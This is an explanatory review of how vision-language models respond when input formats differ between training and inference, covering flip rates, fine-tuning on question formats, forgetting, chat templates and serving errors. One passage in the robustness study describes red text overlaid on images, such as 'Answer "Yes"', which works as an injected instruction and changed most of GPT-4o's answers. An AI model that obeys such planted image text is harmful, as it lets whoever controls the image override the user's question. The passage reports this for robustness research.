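# Robustness of vision-language models to input format shift between training and inference

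## What an input format is and how a mismatch is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The input format is the way content is written, drawn or encoded before the model receives it. For example, a table can be given as HTML code or as a picture, and a position as pixel coordinates or as fractions of the image width. A format shift is a change in format, but not content, between training and inference (when the trained model is used).

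Accuracy often falls after a format shift. The model may lack training on the new format, or the new format may be harder for any model, as a table shrunk to a thumbnail is harder to read than the same table in plain text. More training examples in the new format help in the first case but may do little in the second.

### From file to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes three main parts: an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. Ordinary software, in the form of preprocessing code and a chat template, prepares the input. A user or program makes some format choices before then, such as how to number coordinates, which markup to use for a table, and whether to indicate an object with words or with a red box drawn on the image.

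Model families differ in how they resize images for the encoder. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes the methods used by two open families, InternVL and Qwen-VL. InternVL picks a grid of at most twelve cells that fits the image's shape, resizes the image to that grid and cuts it into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each of which yields 256 visual tokens. Qwen-VL keeps the image whole, resizes it to a target number of pixels and merges every four patches into one visual token. Raising the pixel budget from 224 to 2048 pixels left InternVL's tile count unchanged for 70.2% of questions, while Qwen-VL's token count grew at least 34-fold. The same change in image size can therefore alter one model's input much more than another's.

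The image encoder cuts the prepared image into small squares called patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers mix information between the patches. The result is a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, that represents the image for the language model. The encoder has no format setting for users to change, but its patch grid is fixed, so moving a picture three pixels to the left changes which pixels each patch contains.

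The chat template wraps the user's message and images in fixed text and special tokens, which mark where the message begins, where the image goes and where the answer should start. Templates can differ in the fixed text, the special tokens or the order of the parts. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models consistently perform better when the image comes before the question, across datasets and model families.

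In the last step, the language model writes the answer one token at a time. It assigns each next token a probability p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, x), where v stands for the visual tokens, x for the text of the prompt and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of the answer. Earlier steps affect the answer through v and x, so a change of format at any of those steps alters one of the two and can change which token the model chooses, even where a person would see no difference.

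### What counts as a format shift

A change to an input is a change of format only if the correct answer, and the information needed to find it, survive. New objects in the scene change the content, and heavy blur or noise destroys part of it. Deliberate attacks are also a separate category, because the attacker searches for an alteration that will mislead the model. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) makes much the same distinctions, separating harmless changes, such as a shift of a few pixels or a reworded question, from corruption and attack.

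Some changes are borderline cases of format shift. Tilting a photograph by 30 degrees does not matter to the question "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it may matter to a question about the ball on the left. Small changes of exposure are also borderline, because they alter the pixel values but leave the picture looking nearly the same. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied slight exposure shifts to M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images, and reports that the final answer changed on 9.6% of items for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. Exposure is not strictly a format, but these results show that a barely visible change can alter even strong models' answers.

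### The two-by-two design

Take two formats, A and B, that carry the same content. Train one copy of a model on A and another on B, with the same items and the same amount of training, then test both copies on both formats. Write s(A,B) for the score after training on A and testing on B. Two quantities follow:

mismatch cost = ½ [s(A,A) + s(B,B) − s(A,B) − s(B,A)]

test-format effect = ½ [s(A,A) + s(B,A) − s(A,B) − s(B,B)]

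The mismatch cost is the average advantage of testing a copy on the format it trained on. The test-format effect is the average advantage of testing on A over testing on B, whichever format the copy trained on. Their sum is exactly s(A,A) − s(A,B), the drop that a user of the A-trained copy sees on switching to B. An invented example:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80 | 50 |
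| Trained on B | 60 | 70 |

The copy trained on A scores 80 on A and 50 on B, a drop of 30 points. The copy trained on B scores 70 on B and 60 on A, a drop of only 10. The mismatch effect is ½ (80 + 70 − 50 − 60) = 20 points, and the test-format effect is ½ (80 + 60 − 50 − 70) = 10 points in favor of A. The drops differ because both copies lose 20 points from the mismatch, but the copy trained on A loses another 10 by moving to the harder format, while the copy trained on B gains 10 by moving to the easier one. Training on B raises the score on B from 50 to 70, which is still 10 points below what the copy trained on A scores on A.

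If the top row stayed the same but the copy trained on B had scored 80 on A and 50 on B, the mismatch would account for none of the 30-point drop from A to B, and the test format would account for all of it. Someone who had only the A-trained copy would see scores of 80 and 50 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

Both copies normally start from the same pretrained model, whose training data contained some formats far more often than others. If that data included plenty of A and hardly any B, both copies will do better on A, and the test-format effect will include this advantage. A large test-format effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that B is hard for any model. A clearly positive mismatch cost is easier to interpret, provided that repeated training runs give similar results and the scores are not close to the top or bottom of the scale.

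Few published experiments fill all four cells. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come fairly close with text-only models in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, then trained models either on multiple choice alone or on a mixture of all four formats. For GLM4-9B, full mixed training raised the share of test items solved in every format from 12.08% to 19.61%. Extra multiple-choice training mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and barely changed consistency across formats. This suggests that training is part of the problem, but the experiment cannot separate the two quantities without a copy of the model trained on, for example, open questions alone. Among vision-language models, *AgroGround* (2026) includes a fine-tuning experiment that varies only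 the instruction format.

### What tests of finished models can show

Most published studies take finished models, whose training data outsiders do not know, and vary only the test format. They measure sensitivity to format. A mismatch between training and test formats may well be the cause, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because the training format is unknown.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) held images, questions and answer options fixed and tested 61 types of prompt on ten models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for certain prompts and models. The open models usually scored higher with the simplest prompt than they did on average over all prompts. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. On the MMStar benchmark, it scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt and averaged 55.5% when the extreme prompts were excluded. These results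 fit two explanations: the open models may have trained on wording like the simple prompt, or long prompts may be harder and GPT-4o may handle them better.

Comparing models can help show whether format B is simply harder, since every model should then do worse on it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, capital letters and list numbering in prompts for text-only models. They found that the formats that suited one model only weakly predicted the formats that suited another. When one of two Llama models (with 13 and 70 billion parameters) led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% probability that the other model led by at least two points under another format. So difficulty common to all models cannot be the whole explanation. The rest could come from training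 data, but also from model size or architecture.

### Paired comparison and flips

A paired comparison tests the model on the same items in both formats and compares the results item by item. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between correct and incorrect when only the format changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in formats A and B. It gets 60 right in both, 12 right only in A, 12 right only in B and 16 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 72% in each format, so comparing averages would show no effect, but the flip rate is 24%.

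The difference in accuracy subtracts the changes in one direction from those in the other, (12 − 12)/100, while the flip rate adds them, (12 + 12)/100. The gap between two accuracies can therefore never exceed the flip rate, but it can be far smaller.

Losses and gains often balance, even though a wrong answer has several other options to move to and only one of them is right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains why, though it studied compression rather than format. It compared text models with compressed copies of themselves and found accuracy changes of 0 to 2% beside flip rates of up to 13.6%. When a model answers wrongly, it tends to give its top option only slightly more probability than the runner-up. Wrong answers therefore change more readily than right ones, often twice as readily, and enough of them land on the correct option to make up for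 the losses.

The same thing happens when questions are reworded. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four systems, three of them vision-language models, on paraphrased multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. They detected no change in accuracy for any system, but the answers to 8 to 23% of items changed.

Flip rates are not always comparable across papers, because authors count different things. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would raise their multiple-choice figures by another 20 to 40%. Many other authors count any changed answer. The flip rate also depends on how many versions of each item are tested. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), a study of reordered answer options, gives the upper limit. With K versions of each item and average accuracy a, at most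 a fraction K(1 − a) of the items can change answer, because each such item has at least one wrong answer. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a medical model that flips on 74% of predictions on a chest X-ray dataset and still reaches 78.7% accuracy. If accuracy stays at 78.7% for every wording, two wordings can produce a flip rate of at most 43%, and a rate of 74% requires at least four.

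Some models also give different answers when the same question is repeated. Ok and colleagues asked three closed text models each question twice. The answers from gpt-6-luna differed on 16.8% of items when the question was identical and on 21.0% when the options were reordered. For the other two models, repetition and reordering produced about the same amount of disagreement. Without a repeat baseline, a flip rate for a closed model combines the effect of format with random variation.

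Researchers who test more than two formats usually report a range, which is the best format's score minus the worst format's. Sclar and colleagues found a median range of 7.5 points with ten sampled formats per task, and up to 76 points for one model. Testing more formats can widen a range but not narrow it, so a range means little unless the number of formats is also reported. The worst format's score is the useful number for someone who cannot control how inputs are formatted. A stricter measure is the share of items that a model solves in every format. In the invented example above, the worst format's score is 72%, but the model solves only 60% of items in every format.

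A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a flip rate of zero. One remedy that Ok and colleagues tested combines the answers from an option order and its reverse. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of items with a fixed wrong answer by 6.2 points.

### How common flips are under harmless changes

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on images. They made 27 altered versions of each picture: sideways shifts and padding or cropping of up to 16 pixels, scaling to 90%, rotation by 30 degrees either way, and short red texts laid over the image. They also had a language model reword each question in ten ways and translate it into eleven languages. The questions came from four benchmarks, two of them about text in images. They turned off random sampling for the open models, so any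 change in those models' answers comes from the changed input. They counted any changed answer, which on a yes/no question normally means a switch between correct and incorrect.

On NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about everyday photographs, the 27 visual changes had these effects (for the two closed models, on the first 560 images only):

| Model | Single changes that altered the answer | Images affected at least once |
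|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

The last row is misleading as a measure of format because overlaid texts such as *Answer "Yes"* are instructions, which are closer to an attack than to a format. These texts affected 92% of GPT-4o's images. Sideways shifts alone affected 19% of GPT-4o's images and 17% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at least once. In one case, a two-pixel shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about two butterflies from yes to no.

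Most flips occur in a minority of fragile items. If each of 27 changes had an independent 7% chance of altering an answer, about 86% of images would be affected at least once, but the table shows only 36%. The fragile items are often ones that the model gets wrong anyway. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of NaturalBench questions overall, but on 91% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change, rewording and translation.

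Scaling images to 90% of their size, with no other change, altered 8% of answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2% for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL. Preprocessing likely explains the difference. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels and InternVL resizes to its tile grid, so both largely undo the scaling before the encoder runs, whereas Qwen's token count depends on the pixel count. Shrinking the image and padding it back to its original size, which resizing cannot undo, raised the rates to 5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 6% for InternVL. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds more answer flips when a small resize changes the tiling or token layout than when an equally small one does not.

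The study tested only models that were already trained, so its results cannot show whether a lack of training caused any of these effects. Rotation was the most disruptive change for several models, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that most training images are upright. A mismatch between training and inference is therefore a plausible explanation, but testing it would require training a second copy of the model on rotated images.

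## Fine-tuning on a single question format

Training a second copy of a model on another format can be as simple as rewriting the questions. *AgroGround* fine-tunes two copies of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data for a particular task. Both copies are trained on the same photographs of diseased crops with the same correct answers, and only the format of the questions differs.

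### The experiment

The task is grounding, or linking words to places in an image. The model receives a photograph and an instruction and replies with a list of boxes, each labeled with the name of a disease or, less often, a pest or weed. The boxes use Qwen3-VL's existing coordinate convention, so fine-tuning does not change it.

Instructions come in two formats. A known-target instruction names the disease and asks where it is. A candidate instruction lists four disease names in random order, one true and three false, and asks which disease is present and where. The false names are diseases of the same crop where possible. The correct reply is the same in both formats.

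The "grounding-only" copy trained on 635,977 known-target examples. The "mixed" copy trained on the same examples, with a random half rewritten as candidate instructions. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and all other settings were the same. The researchers tested both copies and the original model on 973 new photographs. The original model's scores are zero-shot because it had no fine-tuning on this task.

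| | Correct name among four | Share of answers naming the first candidate | Correct name and place | Box score (F1) when told the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, zero-shot | 51.7% | 33.8% | 34.3% | 0.319 |
| Grounding-only copy | 29.2% | 88.8% | 19.2% | 0.425 |
| Mixed copy | 72.7% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 0.435 |

The second column excludes answers that name nothing on the list. F1 combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of human-drawn boxes that the model finds. A predicted box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

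Grounding-only training improved the boxes but reduced recognition almost to chance, which is 25% in the first column. Rewriting half of the questions raised recognition by 43.5 points. The two copies' box scores differ by only 0.010 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.022).

### Copying the name from the prompt

In every known-target example, the label in the answer repeats the name in the question. A model can get the label right by copying the name, and training doesn't penalize it for not checking the name against the image. If the model is then given a list of four names, it may also copy one of them without checking the image.

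The errors fit this explanation. The grounding-only copy was right on 89.5% of the photographs whose true name came first in the list, but on only 7 to 12% of the others. Its training contained no lists, so it cannot have learned to prefer the first name from lists where that name was usually correct. Copying from the list doesn't explain every error, because 77 of its 973 answers named a disease not on the list.

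Candidate instructions list possible names, so the model must choose which one to copy. Two tests with altered images show what the mixed copy relies on to choose. It chose correctly 72.7% of the time with the original photographs and 34.0% of the time with a plain gray image instead. The lists alone can therefore account for up to nine points above chance, perhaps because some diseases are the correct answer more often than others. The rest of the 72.7% depends on the photograph. Cutting each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the tiles lowered the score only to 69.8%, so local detail, presumably the look of the spots and lesions, is enough for most of these choices.

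### Asking about one name at a time

If the unfamiliar list were the only problem, removing it should restore the grounding-only copy's performance. To test this, the researchers asked the copy about each of the four names separately, in the known-target wording it had trained on. For each name, they computed the probability that the copy would reply with an empty list, which means the disease is absent. They counted the name with the lowest probability as the copy's choice.

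| | Four names in one question | One name at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, zero-shot | 51.7% | 57.1% |
| Grounding-only copy | 29.2% | 43.0% |
| Mixed copy | 72.7% | 61.4% |

The grounding-only copy gained 13.8 points, and its score no longer depended on where the true name appeared in the list, so part of the collapse comes from the unfamiliar question format. But even with the wording it was trained on, the copy still scored 14.1 points below the original model and 18.4 points below the mixed copy, a loss that a format mismatch cannot easily explain.

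With single names as format A and lists as format B, the formulas for the two-by-two design give rough estimates of ½ (43.0 + 72.7 − 29.2 − 61.4), or about 13 points, for the drop from format mismatch and about 1 point for the test-format effect. The mismatch figure is probably an underestimate, because the mixed copy trained on both formats and not on lists alone. Averaged over the two tests, the mixed copy also scores 31 points higher than the grounding-only copy, a larger difference that neither estimate includes.

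The likely reason is that the two kinds of instruction differ in more than format. A known-target instruction names the disease, while a candidate instruction requires the model to identify it from the image. Grounding-only training therefore gave the model no practice in recognizing diseases, and it lost some of its earlier ability to do so.

The one-at-a-time test measures that ability indirectly. Neither copy saw an empty answer in training, so neither had learned when to give one. Because this is true of both copies, it cannot easily explain the gap between them, although the grounding-only copy saw twice as many known-target questions, all of which had a box as the answer. Both copies also score below the original model on another measure based on the same kind of probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question with a wrong name has a higher empty-answer probability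 than a randomly chosen question with a true name. This chance is 0.706 for the original model, 0.637 for the grounding-only copy and 0.666 for the mixed copy, where 0.5 would be guessing. Mixed training may therefore do some harm too.

How often a model gives an empty answer depends heavily on the training examples. The mixed copy gave an empty answer for only 0.2% of healthy plants. Adding photographs of healthy plants, which made up 12% of the training examples, raised this to 95.0%. The resulting model had learned to recognize healthy plants much better than it had learned to reject a wrong disease name. When the question named the wrong disease for a diseased plant, it gave an empty answer only 30.2% of the time, and a change of wording reduced that to 15.0%.

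### How widely the result holds

Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, shows the same dependence on question format. Trained on a fifth of the data, it chose correctly on 11.9% of photographs after grounding-only training and on 67.5% after mixed training. The first figure is below chance because 71.9% of the grounding-only model's answers listed all four candidates. Qwen usually repeated one name and Gemma usually repeated all of them, but both behaviors are consistent with copying from the prompt.

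The pattern also appears on PlantDoc, a separate collection of web photographs. The original Qwen model scored 44.1% there, the grounding-only copy 27.4% and the mixed copy 52.7%.

Improvement beyond the original model's level transfers less well to new data sources. The researchers retrained the mixed model with healthy plants seven times, leaving out one data source each time, and tested it on photographs from the missing source. Recognition was 56.1%, compared with 51.6% zero-shot and 74.9% when training included every source, so only about a fifth of the gain remained. On PlantDoc, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way fell from 57.5% to 50.1%. Candidate questions appear to prevent the collapse, but most of the further gain depends on training photographs from the same source as the test.

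All these scores come from questions that offered four disease names to choose from. When the researchers asked for the disease without listing options, none of the two-billion-parameter models they tested, including the original and the mixed copy, named it correctly more than 4.6% of the time.

The main comparison and the comparison with Gemma both use only one training run for each copy. Three runs of the closely related model with healthy plants had a standard deviation of 1.1 points in recognition, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 43.5 points, though it could affect some of the smaller differences. The experiment also lacks a copy trained on candidate questions alone, and it compares the two question formats only in small models.

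Some of the labels are also doubtful. A plant pathologist who checked a sample of 159 photographs could see the named disease or pest in 81.8% of them. The clear differences between training methods were in the same direction on the photographs the pathologist confirmed.

### Forgetting after several tasks

Developers often fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn, each with its own answer style, and scores on earlier tasks then tend to fall. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) divides this forgetting into two kinds. In superficial forgetting, the model may still have the knowledge but answers in the style of a later task, for example with a word or a bounding box when the question asks for an option letter. In essential forgetting, the model answers in the right format but gets the content wrong.

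In one experiment, LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained on eight tasks in sequence, and only exact matches counted as correct. The first was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After all eight tasks, a version with all its weights trainable scored 2.95% on ScienceQA. Choosing letters at random would have scored far higher, so the model must have mostly stopped answering with letters.

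Chen and colleagues' remedy is answer style diversification, which rewrites part of each task's training data in other styles. The five styles are yes/no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation. When they rewrite 10% of a task's data, 2.5% goes into each of the four styles the task doesn't already use. The number of examples stays the same.

Suppose a training question asks for the color of a bus and the answer is "red". The yes/no version adds a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. Half of the proposed answers are correct, and a second vision-language model generates the other half, which are plausible but wrong. The same model generates the false options for multiple-choice versions and the explanations. Converting questions this way changes the training data more than using many prompt templates does, because templates usually vary the wording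 of the question but not the form of the answer.

With 20% of the data rewritten, the final ScienceQA score rose from 2.95% to 74.50%. Most of the apparent loss on that task had therefore been a loss of answer style. The average results over all eight tasks are more modest. For models trained with LoRA, Chen and colleagues report:

| Share of data rewritten | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all eight tasks | Change |
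|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.21% | 41.59% | −28.62 |
| 10% | 65.82% | 46.93% | −18.89 |
| 20% | 68.13% | 47.88% | −20.26 |
| 80% | 63.93% | 46.85% | −17.08 |

Rewriting 10% of the data reduced measured forgetting by 9.7 points. Only 5.3 points came from better final accuracy, while the other 4.4 came from lower accuracy just after learning each task, which left less to forget. Rewriting more than 20% did not improve final accuracy further.

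Chen and colleagues treat the remaining forgetting as essential. To reduce it, they penalize changes to the weights that training on earlier tasks altered most. This raised final accuracy from 47.88% to 58.57%.

Some of the remaining loss may come from answer style. One of the eight tasks requires bounding boxes as answers, and its final score under LoRA rose only from 0.85% to 7.05% when the researchers rewrote 20% of the data. None of the five styles uses bounding boxes, so the rewritten data gave the model no practice writing them during later tasks.

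A model that gives a well-formed wrong answer may also still have the knowledge. The grounding-only copy in *AgroGround* usually returned proper boxes with the wrong names, which would count as essential forgetting under Chen and colleagues' definition. But it recovered 13.8 points when the questions presented the names one at a time.

### Capital letters

Even a difference in capitalization, such as "a" versus "A", can look like forgetting. *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same eight tasks and tested it on ScienceQA after each one. Its baseline has several LoRA modules, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to an answer.

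ScienceQA accuracy fell sharply after the second task, TextVQA, which asks about text in images. It rose after the third task, ImageNet, which asks for the names of objects. It then declined, falling sharply again after the fifth task, VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about their photographs.

The answers in TextVQA and VizWiz are mostly lowercase, while ImageNet labels often begin with a capital letter. ScienceQA requires a capital letter as its answer. After the model was fine-tuned on TextVQA, 70.6% of its ScienceQA answers that were correct in meaning were marked wrong only because they were in lowercase.

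The recovery after training on ImageNet is good evidence that much of the science knowledge remained, because practice in naming objects can restore a habit of writing capital letters but is unlikely to bring back forgotten science. Ignoring case when grading would have removed these errors without retraining.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether later training had damaged the experts themselves. After each later task, they froze the experts and retrained only the router on ScienceQA. Accuracy did not return to its original level, which they take as evidence that the experts had lost some of their function. However, accuracy in this test dropped especially sharply after TextVQA and VizWiz, the two tasks with lowercase answers, so capitalization may explain part of this result too.

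One method that limits how far training can change the experts raised the final ScienceQA score from 62.02% to 78.35% and kept the answers in the required format. Chen and colleagues' penalty on weight changes works similarly, so part of its benefit may also come from preserving answer style.

### Text skills lost after training on images

Most vision-language models start from a text-only language model, and training on images can lower its scores on text. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, argue that question format does not fully explain this loss. They extracted the language model from each of six released vision-language models and compared it with a related text-only model on tests without images.

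The losses were largest on four tests with strict rules for the output. Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, and 11.2 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. It lost 14.3 points on GSM8K, which contains math problems, and 9.8 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. It lost only 2.1 points on MMLU and 1.2 on BoolQ, which test knowledge and comprehension.

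MMLU and BoolQ compare the probabilities of fixed answers, whereas the other four tests require written text. Choi and colleagues argue that this difference does not explain the pattern. Scores on GPQA fell by 7.1 to 9.8 points for the three models built on Qwen2 or Qwen2.5, even though the test is multiple choice. Scores on GSM8K fell by at most 2.1 points for the two models built on Qwen3, even though the test requires written solutions.

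Superficial forgetting could still explain these results, although a simple contrast between multiple-choice and open questions cannot. In this version of GPQA, the model writes out its reasoning and software then extracts the final letter, so the form of the answer still matters. The IFEval failures include an essay that stopped short of the required 1,200 words and a reply that cut the compulsory phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". A habit of short answers, learned from questions about images, could produce both errors. Choi and colleagues conclude that the losses depend more on a task's demand for controlled output than on its subject or difficulty. Grading the written answers by meaning, as Xie and colleagues did for capitalization, would help separate lost ability from changed style.

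A comparison with text-only training gives better evidence that training on images matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-VL but had further training on text alone. Compared with the same reference model, it scored the same on IFEval, 5.5 points higher on GSM8K, 4.0 points lower on GPQA, and 2.2 points lower on EQ-Bench. More training does not by itself produce the losses seen in Qwen2.5-VL. However, the two models' training data also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

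Choi and colleagues attribute the damage to a weakened attention sink. When a language model processes a token, it takes information from earlier tokens in proportions called attention. Much of this attention goes to one of the first few tokens, regardless of its content, and this token is called the sink. Training on images changes the matrices that compute attention and can weaken the sink.

Sink strength here is the median of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the share of attention that goes to the sink before any training on images. Qwen3-8B has a sink strength of 2.36 (a share of 91%), and the vision-language models built on it lost 1.8 and 5.4 points on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B has a sink strength of 1.18 (76%), and the models built on it lost 8.9 and 9.6 points. Olmo-3 has a sink strength of 0.24 (56%), and the one model built on it lost 18.7 points.

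A strong sink should be harder to damage, as a short proof shows. Let G be log(a / (1 − a)) before training on images, where a is the sink's share of attention, and let B be the largest change training makes to the difference between the sink's score and any other token's. After training, the share of attention outside the sink is at most 1 / (1 + e^(G − B)). With the median values Choi and colleagues measured, this limit is about 43% for Qwen3-VL and 98% for Qwen2.5-VL.

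The proof concerns attention and does not show that a weaker sink causes wrong answers. Sink strength correlates strongly with IFEval scores, but the six vision-language models share only four underlying language models, which also differ in age, architecture and training data. In a training run with a three-billion-parameter model, most of the drop in IFEval score occurred in the first 1,000 steps, before the sink weakened. The score then partly recovered while the sink continued to weaken. Choi and colleagues reply that sink strength predicts the score at the end of training, not when the drop occurs, but this timing is hard to reconcile with a weaker sink directly causing the drop.

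Attempts to repair the damage afterwards had little success. Choi and colleagues tried seven ways of merging Qwen2.5-VL's weights with those of its text-only counterpart, and none restored the model's IFEval score. Mixing text-only examples into the training on images reduces the damage but uses up part of the training budget.

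## Prompt templates and special tokens

Fine-tuning can make a model dependent on one question format. The fixed text around the question also matters, and errors in it are harder to notice because a chat program adds it without showing it to the user.

### A prompt, token by token

A chat model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, not separate messages. The chat template, a short program that comes with the model, builds that sequence. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, print a full prompt for Gemma 3, an open Google model. Its parts, in order, are:

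| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Beginning-of-sequence token, twice | Opens the input |
| Start-of-turn token and the word "user" | Introduces the user's message |
| Start-of-image token | Introduces the image |
| Image placeholder | Reserves a place for the visual tokens |
| End-of-image token | Closes the image |
| A caption, a question and a request for a short answer | The user's text |
| End-of-turn token | Closes the user's message |
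| Start-of-turn token and the word "model" | Introduces the model's answer |
| The word "Answer:" | Supplies the start of the answer |

The repeated first token is probably a mistake. Raschka, in *why prompt templates matter*, explains that such copies arise when the template inserts the token and the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, then adds another. No error message appears. How the extra token affects Gemma's answers is unknown.

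Among other model families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 each have their own markers around the image, and LLaVA-1.5 has none. Templates can also add whole sentences. For example, the template for Qwen2, a text-only model, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." if the developer gives no general instructions (Hugging Face, *Chat Templates*). Someone who assembles the prompt by hand could easily leave that sentence out.

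Serving software, which runs a trained model for users, has to follow the same conventions. It finds the placeholder and inserts the encoded content there. vLLM, a widely used serving program, expands a single placeholder for an audio model into a start token, enough audio tokens for the recording, and an end token. Image placeholders work in much the same way. If the prompt contains another model family's placeholder, the software may have nowhere to insert the image, or the model may receive the placeholder as ordinary text.

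The order of the image and question in a prompt matters because tokens can usually attend only to earlier ones. Question tokens can therefore attend to the image only when it comes first, while putting the question first lets visual tokens attend to the question. This may be one reason models usually do better with the image first, but that order may also have been more common in their training data.

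A wrong end token can cause errors at the start or end of an answer. If the prompt lacks the token that closes the user's message, the model may extend the question instead of answering it. The model also learns to write an end token when its answer is complete, and the serving software stops generation at that token. If the software is set to stop at a different token, the model may continue past its answer, for example by inventing a reply from the user.

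### Errors in serving software

Software can easily detect a missing placeholder if it checks for one. In the vLLM forum thread *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a user wrote a prompt without a placeholder, and vLLM stopped and reported that it had one image but no place to insert it. The same message appears in another thread, *Multimodal inference guideline?*, about MiniCPM-V, which requires a different placeholder from Qwen's.

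Other errors produce no message. *Vision Language Models*, a documentation page for SGLang, another serving program, warned in April 2025 that users had to choose a template for images themselves. Otherwise, the program used a text-only default template, and the image never reached the model. Losing the image is more than a format shift, but a user who sees only the answers could mistake it for poor vision.

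In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user found that InternVL3 read text in images much less accurately in vLLM than in LMDeploy, another serving program, with nearly the same settings. Someone replied that earlier reports of this problem were due to an incorrect chat template in the model's configuration files, which the developers had since corrected. The user had already confirmed that the template loaded properly, but that check cannot reveal a mistake in the template itself.

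One extra line break in a prompt may make a model's answers worse. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a user gave Qwen3-VL several sets of general instructions at once. vLLM apparently joined them with two line breaks, and the answers became much worse. When the user joined them with one line break, the output exactly matched that of the developer's own service. Two line breaks are no harder to read than one, so a mismatch with the training format is a plausible cause. However, this is a single report about a compressed copy of the model.

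The users found the InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL problems by running similar inputs through two services and comparing the answers. Comparing the exact token sequences would locate this kind of error more directly. vLLM's *Vision Language*, a page of example code, recommends following the prompt format in each model's repository.

### Missing and swapped markers

Forum reports rarely include controlled measurements, but Hua and colleagues tested the effect of markers by changing them. They paired photographs with captions of unrelated scenes and asked what was in either the image or the caption. Their measure, selectivity, is the share of usable answers that describe the requested source minus the share that describe the other one. A model that always uses the right source scores 1, one with no preference scores 0, and one that always uses the wrong source scores −1. GPT-5.4-mini classified which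 source each answer described, and its labels matched those of human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

Among eleven open models, those with special tokens around the image generally had higher selectivity, but they are also newer, so this comparison cannot show that the tokens are responsible. A better test is to change the markers within a single model. This was done with Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B, either by deleting the image markers and the label "Caption:" or by swapping them so that the label introduced the image and the image marker introduced the caption.

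Both changes lowered selectivity, but it stayed above zero even after the swap. Accuracy remained high on questions about the image but fell to about chance on questions about the caption, and below chance for InternVL3.

Visual tokens are easy to recognize without markers. A simple classifier could separate them from caption tokens 99.9% of the time, even before the language model had processed either. A caption is ordinary text, so little identifies it without a label. For Qwen, the effect of deleting or swapping the markers also depended on what the prompt and question called the caption. The effect was small when they called it "text" and large when they called it a "document".

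Deleting the caption label therefore removes information as well as changing the format. To change the format but keep the information, the researchers replaced the markers with made-up labels, such as "Dax:" before the image and "Wug:" before the caption, and asked about Dax or Wug. Qwen and Gemma almost always used the right source, and InternVL3 used it much more often than chance. The models had presumably never seen these labels used this way in training. On this task, then, losing information did more harm than an unfamiliar format. But the task requires only a rough description of a scene, so it could miss damage to finer skills such as reading small print.

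Markers also affect how the model processes the tokens that follow them. The researchers ran each model with its markers in place and saved its internal vectors for the image and caption. They then deleted the markers and put the saved vectors back. Selectivity on caption questions rose from near zero to about 0.6 for Gemma and Qwen, so the vectors for the caption must have retained some information from its label.

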